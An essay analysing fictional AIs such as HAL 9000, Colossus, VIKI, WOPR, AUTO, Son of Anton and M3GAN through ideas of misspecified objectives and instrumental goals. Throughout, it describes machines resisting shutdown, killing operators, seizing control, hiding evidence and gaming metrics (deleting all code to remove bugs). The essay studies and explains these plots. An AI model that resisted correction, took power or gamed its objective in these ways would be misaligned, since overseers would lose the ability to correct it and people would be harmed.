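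In his most famous lines, Reese warns Sarah that the Terminator can't be bargained with, feels no pity, remorse or fear, and will never stop until she is dead. He is describing a weapon that has a single target and no feelings. People readily apply the speech to Skynet and hear cruelty in it, which adds to the confusion about Skynet's motives. The opening titles, which Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* reproduces, have already announced a "war to exterminate mankind" without giving any reason for it.

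Viewers probably mistake Skynet's motive for hatred mainly because the films give it no goal beyond survival. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is clearly trying to fill a cauldron, but the films show Skynet doing almost nothing except killing people, so killing people looks like its purpose. A single line about what else Skynet was trying to do, however dull, would have made that mistake much less likely.

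### Does it matter whether Skynet is conscious?

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that whether Skynet is conscious or has only a crude programmed goal of self-preservation is "beside the point", because either way the fault lies in an objective without proper constraints. It contrasts Skynet, which kills to preserve itself, with HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills to preserve its mission.

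Whether Skynet is self-aware makes no difference to the people under the missiles, and the plot doesn't depend on it either. The speech in *Terminator 2* would still explain the war without the word "self-aware", because it describes a network that controls nuclear weapons, acts to stay switched on, and has operators who are about to switch it off.

The argument is weaker as a guide to prevention, which depends heavily on where the drive to survive comes from. If a programmer wrote self-preservation into Skynet, an engineer could find it and remove it, but there may be nothing to remove if survival is an instrumental goal. A network ordered only to guard American airspace would have the same reason to resist being switched off as Russell's coffee-fetching robot. And if Skynet is conscious and doesn't want to die, its operators face a moral question as well as a technical one. Brookings acknowledges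 that conscious systems might deserve rights, but sets this aside as a separate debate.

Consciousness could also affect how the war ends. A program whose only goal is survival would have no reason to keep killing once killing stopped making it safer, but a conscious machine might have come to hate the people who tried to destroy it, and might continue out of revenge. The films don't show which Skynet would do, because the human resistance never stops fighting and Skynet is never safe.

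## HAL 9000, Colossus and VIKI: machines that keep to their orders

Most of the harm that HAL 9000, Colossus and VIKI do can be traced to their orders. By contrast, the first two *Terminator* films mention no order that could explain Skynet's attack.

The orders go wrong in two ways. *Conflicting orders* are instructions that may each be harmless alone, but that a machine can't carry out together by any method its makers would accept. An *over-broad order* is a single instruction whose wording allows far more than the people who gave it intended, and is a kind of misspecified objective. HAL has conflicting orders, at least according to the sequel, while Colossus and VIKI have over-broad ones. Withdrawing one of HAL's orders would end the conflict, whereas the orders given to Colossus and VIKI would need new limits.

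### What happens aboard the *Discovery*

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. Unlike Bowman and Poole, HAL knows that they are following a radio signal from a black monolith, an alien object that scientists dug up on the Moon.

Filmsite's *2001*, a scene-by-scene synopsis, gives most of the relevant dialogue in order. HAL tells a BBC interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information. Later it asks Bowman whether he has second thoughts about the mission, and mentions the tight security and the rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling its psychology report on the crew, and HAL agrees. HAL then immediately announces that the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that links the ship to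 Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

Bowman fetches the unit and can find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control then reports that an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree that if the unit keeps working, they will have to disconnect HAL's higher functions. HAL reads their lips through the window.

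When Poole goes outside to put the AE-35 unit back, HAL kills him with his own pod before he can finish the test, so nobody finds out whether the unit would have failed. Bowman goes after the body, and while he is away HAL turns off life support for the three sleepers. It then refuses to let Bowman back in. He forces his way through an airlock without a helmet and pulls out HAL's memory modules one by one. As HAL shuts down, a recorded briefing plays in which an official, Heywood Floyd, describes the monolith and explains that only HAL has known about it during the voyage.

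### Why HAL does it

A University of Illinois course page reproduces HAL's exchange with Bowman at the pod bay doors. HAL tells him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize, and that it can't allow the two men to disconnect it. Unlike Skynet, HAL names a goal beyond its own survival, so it may want to stay switched on only to complete the mission. But this doesn't explain how the trouble began, because HAL reports the antenna fault before anyone has threatened it.

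Kubrick's explanation was more psychological. He told Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar* that HAL had an acute emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility", and compared this to a nervous breakdown. He said most computer theorists believed that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy. His explanation fits the scenes in which HAL blames human error and then kills the man who is about to prove it wrong, but it doesn't explain why such a reliable computer made the mistake.

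Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explained HAL's behavior in the novel he published shortly after the film's release. HAL's makers built it to give accurate information, then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it talks to every day. The strain produces something like guilt, and HAL begins to make mistakes. When it learns it may be disconnected, it thinks this means death, since it has never slept and doesn't know it could wake up.

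Kubrick thought of HAL as more than an appliance. He told Gelmis about HAL's nervous breakdown, and *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes a script draft from February 1966, which Kubrick seems to have written mostly by himself, that describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". The commentary site Mind Matters (2026) prefers what it takes to be Kubrick's version, in which the machine only puts one order above another, and argues that a machine can't form a conscience any more than a toaster can.

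Peter Hyams put Clarke's explanation on screen in the sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984). HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, says HAL became paranoid because it "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". He means the National Security Council at the White House. The *2001* entry in a University of Southern California project on computers in film argues that the speech makes HAL human again and would have seemed plausible to audiences who had lived through the 1970s.

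The explanation predates the sequel. The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey* reproduces part of a draft from December 1965 in which Poole asks HAL whether the mission has a hidden purpose, and HAL falsely says it has none. Later in the draft, after Bowman has disconnected HAL, a specialist on Earth called Simonson explains that HAL's training in truthfulness clashed with the order to lie and produced neurotic symptoms. Simonson suspects that the symptoms centred on the antenna because HAL blamed Earth for its predicament, and that HAL came to see people as its tormentors. This HAL is much closer to a resentful rebel than the one in the finished film.

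Kubrick tried at least one other way of explaining HAL. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* shows a script page in which a second computer, introducing itself as "Hal's friend", advises Bowman to go ahead with the disconnection. None of this is in the finished film. Abrams reports that Kubrick dropped the narration and drastically cut the explanatory scenes in the last months of work.

Someone who had seen only the 1968 film could learn HAL's own explanation, because HAL states it, and could infer Kubrick's from HAL's boasts and its refusal to admit an error. The conflict between orders is much harder to infer. There are clues: HAL claims never to have distorted information, it questions Bowman about the secrecy just before its first mistake, and Floyd's recording confirms that it was keeping a secret. But nobody in the film mentions a duty to tell the crew the truth or suggests that keeping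 the secret troubled HAL, so a viewer could only guess at that. Kubrick was content with this, and told Gelmis that some ambiguity was valuable because it let the audience fill in the film for themselves.

### How killing the crew settles the conflict

In *2010*, Chandra says HAL was designed to process information accurately, without distortion or concealment. The White House ordered that the monolith be concealed from Bowman and Poole. HAL can try to satisfy both requirements in several ways.

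| What HAL could do | Does it avoid distortion and concealment? | Does it keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Bowman and Poole the truth | Yes | No |
| Lie when they ask | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | No | Yes |
| Kill them | Yes, from then on, because nobody is left to deceive | Yes |

Only killing the crew satisfies both orders, and neither order gives HAL a reason not to. Mickey's instructions to the broom in *Fantasia* had the same gap, because they didn't count drowning as a bad outcome. HAL can also finish the mission alone. Chandra says the planners had programmed it to do so if the crew died.

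Conflicting orders don't always lead a machine to kill. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. It approaches until the danger outweighs the order, backs away until the order prevails again, and ends up running in circles. Brookings mentions *RoboCop* (1987), whose cyborg policeman freezes when his directives clash. These machines get stuck because a rule forbids the action that would resolve the conflict, whereas HAL has no rule against killing. Clarke had once considered giving it one. In the earliest draft of *2001*, HAL's forerunner is a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates, which oversees a study of hibernation for long space flights. When its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men as a demonstration, it refuses because Asimov's laws forbid it to harm them.

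HAL's conflicting instructions explain less than Chandra implies. The three hibernating astronauts already knew about the monolith and had trained separately for that reason, so HAL had no need to lie to them. Their deaths make more sense as a precaution against anyone who might wake up and help disconnect HAL, which kills nobody until it has lip-read Bowman and Poole discussing its disconnection. The most likely reading of the two films together is that the conflict caused HAL to malfunction and the threat of disconnection led it to kill.

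In *2010*, a new crew restarts HAL and needs it to fire the *Discovery*'s engines, which will save them but leave HAL behind to be destroyed. They lie to HAL about the danger at first, but Chandra eventually tells it the truth, and it goes through with the burn. If HAL had valued its survival above everything, it should have refused.

Brookings treats HAL as a case of obedience, chilling because it followed its mission logic and not because it went insane. This reading fits what HAL says at the pod bay doors, but not Kubrick's description of HAL as having a breakdown or Chandra's diagnosis of paranoia. HAL also refuses a direct command from the captain, so it is obedient only to the people who planned the mission, at the expense of the people on board.

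Responsibility for the deaths depends partly on what those planners could have known. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort failures by the human intention behind them. They call a failure negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. HAL's failure seems to fit that category. Nobody at the White House wanted the crew dead, but Chandra could have told them what an order to lie would do if they had asked him.

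### Colossus and the order to prevent war

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, has no conflict of this kind. The United States gives a computer called Colossus complete control of its nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without emotions can't panic or be provoked. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain so that nobody, including himself, can tamper with it.

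Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The machines exchange mathematics until the scientists can no longer follow, and then the American and Soviet leaders cut the link. Colossus and Guardian respond by launching missiles. The leaders restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it. When the military later tries to disable the warheads under cover of routine maintenance, Colossus detonates two of them in their silos, killing thousands of people. It tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war, and that it has done so.

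The takeover follows from that purpose. Governments are free to start wars, so the surest way to prevent war is to take that freedom away. People who might disarm Colossus threaten its control, so it needs to watch and deter them. The explosions in the silos don't violate the order, because an execution is not a war. The people who wanted to prevent war presumably also wanted to save lives and keep governing themselves, but the order, as Colossus describes it, includes neither goal.

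Viewers never see Colossus's program, so they can't confirm that it was ordered to prevent all war. The Americans wanted a deterrent against a particular enemy, and most of the evidence for the broader order comes from Colossus itself, which has a motive to present its rule as what people asked for. By the end it also promises to abolish famine and disease, which goes well beyond defense.

A reader and an editor worked out a passage on Colossus beneath an article by AISafety.info. The passage puts more weight on the collusion between the two machines. It describes the plot as a takeover through instrumental convergence, in which the machines compare their situations and decide to seize power, too fast for anyone to notice. The speed matters because it deprives Forbin of any chance to correct the system. But Colossus demands the connection to Guardian before the two machines have talked, so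 their conversation can't be the whole cause.

### VIKI and the Three Laws

Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) takes its premise from Asimov's 1950 collection of the same name. Its robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first set out in "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

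The laws are ranked by priority, which settles most conflicts between them. VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes the robots, never has to choose between the Second Law and the First. It uses the company's newest household robots to confine people to their homes, and the robots attack anyone who resists. Near the end, VIKI explains its reasoning to the detective Del Spooner.

1. Robots must not let human beings come to harm through inaction.
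2. Human beings do each other enormous harm, through war and by poisoning the planet.
3. Robots that leave them free to do so are therefore breaking the First Law.
4. Robots can prevent the harm only by taking control.
5. People will order them to stop, but the Second Law gives way to the First.
6. Some people will resist, and robots may injure or kill them in order to protect humanity as a whole.

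Only the sixth premise fails. The First Law protects *a* human being, and its ban on injury has no exception for injuries that would benefit everyone else. VIKI replaces the individual with the species and then weighs lives against each other. It calls its logic undeniable, but this step doesn't follow from the laws.

The two halves of the First Law can conflict, and Asimov didn't rank them. In his story "Liar!", as AISafety.info points out, a robot will hurt people whether it tells them the truth or hides it, and the law gives it no way to choose. VIKI's one possible defence is that it faced the same dilemma and picked the smaller harm. But if every choice would injure someone, VIKI had reason to look for a less harmful plan, and it had far more options than the robot in "Liar!".

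A robot once weighed lives in the same way when it rescued Spooner, but with better justification than VIKI has. After a car crash, it pulled him out of a river and left a girl to drown because it put his chance of survival at 45 percent and hers at 11 percent. Spooner has hated robots ever since. But the robot could reach only one of them in time and injured neither, while VIKI's plan requires robots to attack people who would otherwise have been safe from them.

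Rejecting the sixth premise doesn't make the First Law safe. The first five are enough to justify a bloodless takeover if "harm" includes war and pollution but not the loss of freedom, and if only robot rule can prevent that harm. The law is too broad in its clause about inaction, which doesn't limit how much harm a robot must prevent or how far it may go in controlling people to do so.

Asimov had noticed this himself. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four great computers manage the world economy and begin to make small errors. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are making the errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence, because they have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity. The worst that happens to anyone is the loss of a job, and Calvin thinks the world is in better hands. In the 1980s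 Asimov made the extension explicit as a "Zeroth Law", which places humanity above any individual. The film's plot is therefore more faithful to Asimov than it may look, although his computers take control without an army.

### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson had already written a stricter version in his novelette "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in 1947. Black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The main character, Underhill, sells an older make of household robot, and the humanoids put him out of business almost immediately.

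The humanoids keep their promise. They cook, clean and build, and they forbid anything that might hurt someone, including driving, sharp tools and most sports. They also consider unhappiness harmful, so they treat people who remain unhappy with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, Sledge, built them on a distant planet after a terrible war, hoping to prevent another. He tries to destroy the machinery that controls them and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, no longer believing that he invented them. At the end of the story, Underhill pretends to be happy so that they won't operate on him too.

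The story is stricter than *I, Robot* because it needs nothing like VIKI's sixth premise. The humanoids protect each person separately, without sacrificing some people to save others or putting the species above the individual, and each prohibition prevents some injury. A ban on killing would have stopped HAL, Colossus and VIKI, but it would hardly affect the humanoids. Their directive also includes "obey", but this doesn't help because they always put guarding people first.

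Williamson's version is also the hardest to dismiss as bad reasoning, because the humanoids don't make a mistake like VIKI's, which Spooner could in principle have pointed out. Underhill would need to persuade them that a life without risk or useful work is itself a harm, and the directive gives them no reason to agree.

### Are these machines indifferent?

Judging by their plots, HAL, Colossus and VIKI are mostly indifferent optimizers. They harm people who obstruct their goals, and an apology would not stop them. But all three talk, and audiences tend to remember them as personalities. The American Film Institute ranked HAL 13th on its list of the greatest film villains.

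VIKI is the weakest case for the label. It appears as a woman's face made of light and compares people to children. The robots under its control glow red at the chest to show the audience that they have turned bad. *I, Robot* is also a detective story, so it needs a culprit, and VIKI acts like one. It hides its plan and sends robots to kill Spooner when he gets too close. Each of these acts serves its goal, but together they make VIKI look like a murderer.

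Colossus has no face and communicates only in text until it has the scientists build it a voice, which it then uses to lecture people. It keeps Forbin under constant surveillance and criticises the way he mixes a martini. When it has programmers shot for trying to sabotage it, it orders their bodies left for a day where they fell. A machine concerned only with preventing war might leave the bodies there as a warning. Colossus's prediction that Forbin will come to love it is harder to explain that way. Perhaps people who love their ruler plot against it less, but the prediction sounds like vanity.

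HAL is the most difficult case because it seems to have feelings, as Kubrick intended. It says it enjoys working with people, is proud of its record, and tells Bowman it is afraid while he removes its memory. Before that, it admits to "some very poor decisions" and promises to do better. Shmoop takes this plea as a ploy by a machine that will say anything to stay connected. It may be, but it is also HAL's first admission of error, and a frightened person might say the same thing and mean it. Bowman tells the BBC that HAL's makers programmed it to act as if it had emotions so that it would be easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

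We can explain HAL's behavior without settling this. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), a draft of a book chapter, the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the chess computer Deep Blue an "intentional system" because people can predict its moves by crediting it with beliefs and desires. He doesn't think this is quite enough for legal guilt, partly because a chess program has no opportunity to do anything wrong. HAL has plenty of opportunity, and its beliefs and desires could make it dangerous even if it felt nothing. If it does feel fear, it fears for itself and need not hate the crew.

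The film comes closest to showing pure indifference when HAL kills the three sleeping astronauts. HAL doesn't speak, and the only signs of their deaths are the warning displays and the beeping of the life support system. Kubrick's breakdown theory is the main obstacle to calling HAL an optimizer here, because a mind in an emotional crisis is not calmly choosing the best means to an end. On that theory, HAL is a conscious machine that has fallen ill, rather than a resentful rebel or an indifferent optimizer.

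## Literal machines in WarGames, WALL-E and television comedy

HAL, Colossus and VIKI have enough personality for audiences to take them for villains. Plainer machines that only carry out the literal words of an instruction appear in *WarGames*, *WALL-E*, individual television episodes and sitcoms. The idea is much older. AISafety.info cites the story of King Midas, tales of genies and some Jewish golem legends, in which people get exactly what they asked for without having thought through the consequences. The broom in *Fantasia* is another example.

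### A war game with real missiles

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) opens with a US Air Force drill in which missile crews believe that a nuclear war has started. They are ordered to launch, and many refuse to turn their keys. An engineer called McKittrick therefore has the crews replaced by a computer, the WOPR, which simulates nuclear wars day and night. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) quotes a description from the film, in which the WOPR estimates damage, counts the dead and "looks for ways to improve the score".

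In WarGames, David Lightman, a schoolboy looking for unreleased computer games, accidentally dials into a military computer called the WOPR. He chooses "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list and plays the Soviet side. When he disconnects, the WOPR keeps playing, showing simulated Soviet bombers and missiles on the screens of the officers who would order a real counterattack. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?"

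Stephen Falken designed the program to practise nuclear war without anyone dying. *Wargames (1983)*, a University of Padua handout of dialogue from the film, includes his explanation that computers could learn from mistakes that people couldn't risk making. A practice war has to resemble a real one, so Falken had no reason to make the program score the two differently. This did no harm until McKittrick connected the program to the missiles.

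Critics have usually read the WOPR's reply as childlike. Mandel cites Paul Edwards, who compares the program to a child playing a game with no understanding of reality and no stake in it. She thinks this underrates the WOPR's question, because computer games do blur the line between the screen and the world. But the plot may not need either reading to explain the machine's motive. The WOPR may be unable to tell a game from a war, or it may be able to but ignore the difference because the points are the same. Its last move fits the second possibility slightly better. After the officers learn that no missiles have landed and call off their counterattack, it starts guessing the launch codes for the real American missiles, which a purely imaginary war wouldn't require.

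Nobody can unplug the computer, because the missiles will launch if it goes dead. Falken and David instead have it play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". It offers Falken a game of chess, which it had also suggested to David before they started the war game.

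At the end of WarGames, the WOPR's goal is still to win, and it has not learned to pity anyone. It stops because it has learned that this particular game has no winner, so everyone's survival depends on that being true. Falken complains that the people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses". If the WOPR had found a single winning scenario with losses they would accept, it would have had no reason to stop.

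### AUTO's 700-year-old order

In Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008), people still live aboard the starliner *Axiom* seven centuries after the Buy n Large corporation evacuated humanity from a poisoned Earth. Robots do everything for them, and the autopilot, AUTO, steers the ship. When a probe called EVE brings back a living plant, the sign that people can go home, AUTO tries to get rid of it.

In Stanton and Jim Reardon's *WALL-E* screenplay, the captain orders AUTO to explain itself, and AUTO plays him a secret message from 2110. In it, Buy n Large's chief executive, already wearing emergency breathing equipment, announces that the clean-up has failed. He tells the autopilots to take control of everything and never return to Earth. The captain points out that the message is nearly 700 years old and holds up the plant as proof that the executive was wrong, but AUTO calls this "irrelevant".

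The chief executive's order was reasonable when he gave it, unlike the First Law in *I, Robot*, which was too broad from the start. He explained that toxic air had made Earth uninhabitable, but he didn't make the order depend on the air staying toxic, and he named nobody who could cancel it. AUTO acts only on the order, even though it has his explanation on file.

The captain calls this mutiny, which is not quite fair, because his own superiors instructed AUTO to take over, and it still obeys him wherever those instructions leave room. Unlike HAL, which kept its secret from the crew until it was being shut down, AUTO reveals a top-secret recording because the captain tells it to. It is much less careful about the purpose of its instructions than about obeying them. It assures the captain that people will survive on the *Axiom*, then tilts the ship so violently during their fight that thousands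 of passengers slide down the deck, followed by a loose monorail car.

In WALL-E, the captain stands up, probably for the first time in his life, and switches AUTO from automatic to manual. AUTO is hardly corrigible, since it fought him with a taser to prevent this, but its makers gave it a manual switch that works.

Stanton's early version of *WALL-E* was closer to *R.U.R.*, with WALL-E leading the ship's robots in a *Spartacus*-style rebellion against the jelly-like remnants of the human race. The finished film still has runaway robots, but they fight to get the humans home, and the dangerous machine is following orders.

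### Spare parts in *Doctor Who*

In Steven Moffat's *Doctor Who* episode "The Girl in the Fireplace" (2006), a time traveller called the Doctor boards a wrecked spaceship of the 51st century. He finds no crew, but he does find a human eye in one of the cameras and a human heart wired into the machinery. The ship's clockwork repair robots had orders to fix it, and when they ran out of parts they used the crew, since, as the Doctor remarks, nobody had told them not to.

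This is about as close as television has come to Yudkowsky's machine that uses people for their atoms. The robots use a human heart because they need a pump, not because they resent the crew or see them as a danger.

The ship still lacks a computer, and the robots want to use the brain of Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV, as the replacement. They open windows into 18th-century France and search her life for the moment when she is 37, the same age as the ship. The characters never learn why the robots want her in particular, but the last shot shows the ship's name on the hull, *SS Madame de Pompadour*. The robots apparently took the shared name to mean that her brain would fit the ship.

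The Doctor strands them in Versailles by smashing through the last window on horseback. Cut off from the ship, they have nothing left to repair, and they wind down and stop. A machine that valued its own survival, as Skynet seems to, would have looked for another way to keep going.

### "Keep Summer safe"

The animated comedy *Rick and Morty* follows Rick, a brilliant and callous scientist, and his grandson Morty. In "The Ricks Must Be Crazy" (2015), written by Dan Guterman, they stop on an alien planet with Morty's sister, Summer. According to the Rick and Morty Wiki's page on the episode, Rick's flying car won't start, so he and Morty go inside the battery to fix it and leave Summer in her seat. On the way, Rick tells the car, "Keep Summer safe."

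The order resembles the one the doll follows in *M3GAN*, and it mentions only Summer. She spends the rest of the episode trying to extend it to the other people on the planet.

| What Summer has forbidden so far | What the car does next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It slices a man who approaches into cubes |
| Killing | It paralyses another man |
| Physical injury as well | It makes a copy of a policeman's dead son, which melts in his arms |
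| Psychological harm as well | It negotiates peace between the planet's humans and its giant telepathic spiders, in return for her safety |

The car never repeats anything Summer has forbidden, but it switches to whichever remaining option is most likely to keep her safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that her chance of staying safe is 99.9% if the car kills a stranger, 99.8% if it paralyses him, and 99% if it lets him tap on the window and wander off. If Summer bans killing, the car paralyses him instead. To make it choose the harmless option, she has to forbid everything that scores above 99%, but she has no list of those things and learns what they are by watching the car do them to people.

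In Soares's scoring, a ban puts an enormous penalty on one option but none on similar ones, so a machine that searches well will end up choosing one of those. A more capable machine can find more of them.

Summer does better once she forbids a kind of result instead of particular methods. Her final rule covers both bodily and mental harm, which makes it roughly Asimov's First Law without the clause about inaction. But a broad ban only rules things out, so it can't make the car prefer a small harmless plan to a vast one. The treaty is by far the biggest thing the car does, since it changes a planet's politics to protect one teenager. It is partly luck that the best remaining plan was a good one. When Rick returns from the battery, he blames Summer because his ice cream is full of flies, which the treaty requires for the spiders' benefit.

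The car takes Summer's first protest, a scream at the sight of a diced man, as one new rule. Russell's robot, which learns what people value by watching them, would have taken it as evidence about many other things she wouldn't like. When she complains, the car tells her that its function is to keep her safe, not to keep her "totally stoked" about the general vibe, and adds that this is how she talks. It can predict her reaction well enough to parody it, which makes it the kind of machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

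Guterman also put a story of grievance in the episode. The car's battery contains a miniature universe whose inhabitants generate Rick's electricity without knowing it, which Morty calls slavery. When Zeep, a scientist from inside the battery, learns the truth, he attacks Rick and later tries to kill him. The people who power the car have good reason to hate Rick, but the car does most of the damage on the planet outside without hating anyone. Syfy chose the car as the most startling moment of the show's first three seasons.

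### Son of Anton removes the bugs

In the last season (2019) of *Silicon Valley*, an HBO sitcom about a start-up called Pied Piper, the programmer Gilfoyle uses Son of Anton, an AI he built, to find and remove bugs in the company's code. His colleague Dinesh discovers that code has vanished. Gilfoyle supposes that Son of Anton found that deleting all the software was the most efficient way to get rid of all the bugs, and he defends this as technically and statistically correct. He can't be certain this is what happened, because a neural network is something of a black box.

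An invented example shows why Son of Anton would choose deletion. Suppose the software has 500 bugs, and a programmer fixes 480 of them but introduces 10 new ones. That leaves 30 bugs, while deleting the software leaves none. If the score is the number of bugs remaining, repair can only match deletion by removing every bug. Gilfoyle wanted software that still did its job and had fewer bugs, but he didn't specify that it should still work because no human programmer would need to be told.

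He could add a ban on deleting the software, but he would soon be in Summer's position. Son of Anton could replace each program with one that does nothing and so has no bugs. If he insisted that every feature remain, it could switch off the error reports, provided that its score is based on reported bugs. A better instruction would reward working software, but somebody would have to define "working".

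Gilfoyle has also asked Son of Anton to get lunch. It orders a colossal quantity of hamburger meat, which is cheap by the pound.

### Small stakes and stupid machines

*WarGames* is a thriller without a villain, unless McKittrick's faith in automation counts, but it needs a countdown to nuclear war to keep the audience worried. Comedy can work with lower stakes, such as the truckload of meat in *Silicon Valley*. The joke is the gap between what somebody said and what they meant, and viewers only laugh if they can supply the missing words, so the writer has to make the instruction and the mistake clear. *Silicon Valley* explains Son of Anton's reasoning in one sentence, while HAL's conflicting orders in *2001* weren't explained on screen until the sequel 16 years later.

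These stories also shift the blame from the machine to the person who instructed it. Son of Anton has no sinister voice or red eye to distract from Gilfoyle, who wrote a bad instruction and won't admit it. Rick never asks how his three-word order to the car affected the people around it.

The drawback of the comedy is that it makes the machines look like fools. A viewer who is laughing has little cause to notice that, in these plots, cleverness doesn't make a machine safe. Summer's car is clever enough to arrange a peace that two warring species had failed to make, and her bans keep failing because it is so clever. But a robot that wants a woman's brain because a ship has her name seems to need better programming or a little common sense, so an audience could easily conclude that a cleverer machine would be safe.

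Surveys of screen AI can also easily leave out comedy. The designer Christopher Noessel included *WarGames*, *WALL-E* and the *Rick and Morty* episode in his long list for *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018). But he warned that in comedies it is hard to tell what is true in the story's world and what is just part of the joke, so he dropped the Fembots of *Austin Powers*. He gave each long-running series a single line. For *Doctor Who* he suggested the Daleks, who hate everyone, so a survey on those terms would miss the repair robots.

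Son of Anton, the foolish AI in *Silicon Valley*, eventually becomes dangerous. The Pied Piper team builds it into the company's new network to make the network run more efficiently, and this time it succeeds. In the final episode they realise that it has taught itself to break encryption, which Gilfoyle demonstrates by using it to get into Dinesh's car. Releasing the network could expose every bank and weapons system in the world, so they sabotage the launch. The sabotaged network makes phones emit a sound that brings rats swarming into the streets. The team keeps the reason for the failure secret, and the public remembers Pied Piper as the company whose technology didn't work.

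## M3GAN and the order to protect a child

*M3GAN* is a horror film about an order very like the one Rick gives his car in *Rick and Morty*. A toy designer tells a robot doll, M3GAN, to keep a child from harm, and the doll starts killing whoever threatens or upsets the girl. Gerard Johnstone directed the film from a script by Akela Cooper, and it opened in American cinemas in January 2023, a month after its premiere. For most of the story, M3GAN seems hostile to people only because they are a danger to the child. Then, in the last few minutes, she attacks the child too. Whether M3GAN is an indifferent optimizer for the whole film depends on whether that attack still follows from the order.

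### How Gemma came to give the order

Eight-year-old Cady loses her parents in a car crash and goes to live with her aunt Gemma, a roboticist at a Seattle toy company called Funki. Gemma does not know how to look after a grieving child. She has been secretly using company resources to build M3GAN (Model 3 Generative Android), a girl-sized doll, and her boss, David, has told her to stop. According to The Movie Spoiler, she finishes the doll because Cady is delighted by Bruce, a robot from Gemma's college days that she controls with a pair of gloves, and says she would never need another toy if she had one like it.

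Gemma pairs M3GAN with Cady by having Cady hold her fingers in place and say her name, which registers her as M3GAN's "primary user". Gemma gives the order separately, and Movie Quotes and More quotes it as "Your goal is to protect Cady from harm, both physical and emotional." She sets no limit on M3GAN's methods and doesn't mention anyone else's safety. She cuts short M3GAN's questions about death, telling her that everything dies and that they shouldn't make a big deal of it. When M3GAN asks whether she will die, Gemma drops the subject.

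The order to protect Cady from emotional harm is more dangerous than the order to protect her from physical harm. A careful guardian can keep a child away from most physical dangers, but nobody can keep an orphan from being sad, and recovering from a death is painful. When Cady's therapist, Lydia, makes her cry, M3GAN objects. Lydia says she didn't intend to, and M3GAN answers, "And yet, that's what happened." M3GAN judges by results, so she treats crying in therapy as the same kind of harm as crying over a bully.

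Lydia warns Gemma that Cady may come to see the doll as her main caregiver and that the attachment could be too hard to undo. Like the broom in *Fantasia*, M3GAN can't do her job once she is switched off. Cady's attachment gives her a second reason to stay on, because losing her would hurt Cady, and Gemma has told M3GAN to keep Cady from being hurt. M3GAN can strengthen this reason just by being good company. Cady slaps Gemma when she eventually takes the doll away.

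### From the dog to Cady

M3GAN's first victim is Dewey, the dog of Gemma's neighbor Celia. He bites Cady and damages M3GAN. Gemma threatens to put the dog down herself if nobody else will, then goes to the authorities without result. M3GAN kills him and hides the body. The next victim is Brandon, a boy who torments Cady on an outing to gather chestnuts. M3GAN tears at his ear until it comes off, tells him that this is the part where he runs, and chases him until he falls onto a road, where a car kills him. Celia keeps harassing Gemma and Cady about her missing dog, so M3GAN shoots her with a nail gun and sprays her with insecticide.

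Gemma grows suspicious and finds M3GAN's video logs corrupted or deleted. She switches the doll off and takes her to Funki's laboratory, but the company's investors approve the product. Gemma drives Cady home and leaves her colleagues Tess and Cole to shut M3GAN down permanently. M3GAN wakes up, nearly hangs Cole and causes an explosion. On her way out, she kills David and his assistant, Kurt, in an elevator and arranges the scene to look like a murder-suicide. Then she steals a car, drives to Gemma's house and announces that she will be Cady's only caretaker.

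| Victim | Best explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey | The order | He has bitten Cady |
| Brandon | The order | He is hurting Cady |
| Celia | The order, read loosely | She upsets Cady, though she has not injured her |
| Cole | Self-protection | He is shutting M3GAN down |
| David and Kurt | Neither, or only weakly | They see her escaping, but David wants to sell her, not destroy her |
| Gemma | Both | She wants M3GAN gone, and M3GAN thinks her a bad guardian |
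| Cady | Self-protection at most | The order forbids it |

Self-protection need not be a separate motive when M3GAN attacks Cole and Gemma, since it also serves her order to protect Cady. She plans to cripple Gemma but keep her alive, which would spare Cady another death in the family. TV Tropes notes that M3GAN and Gemma both try desperately to stop Cady from seeing them fight. M3GAN's effort to hide the fight is what one would expect from a machine ordered to prevent emotional harm.

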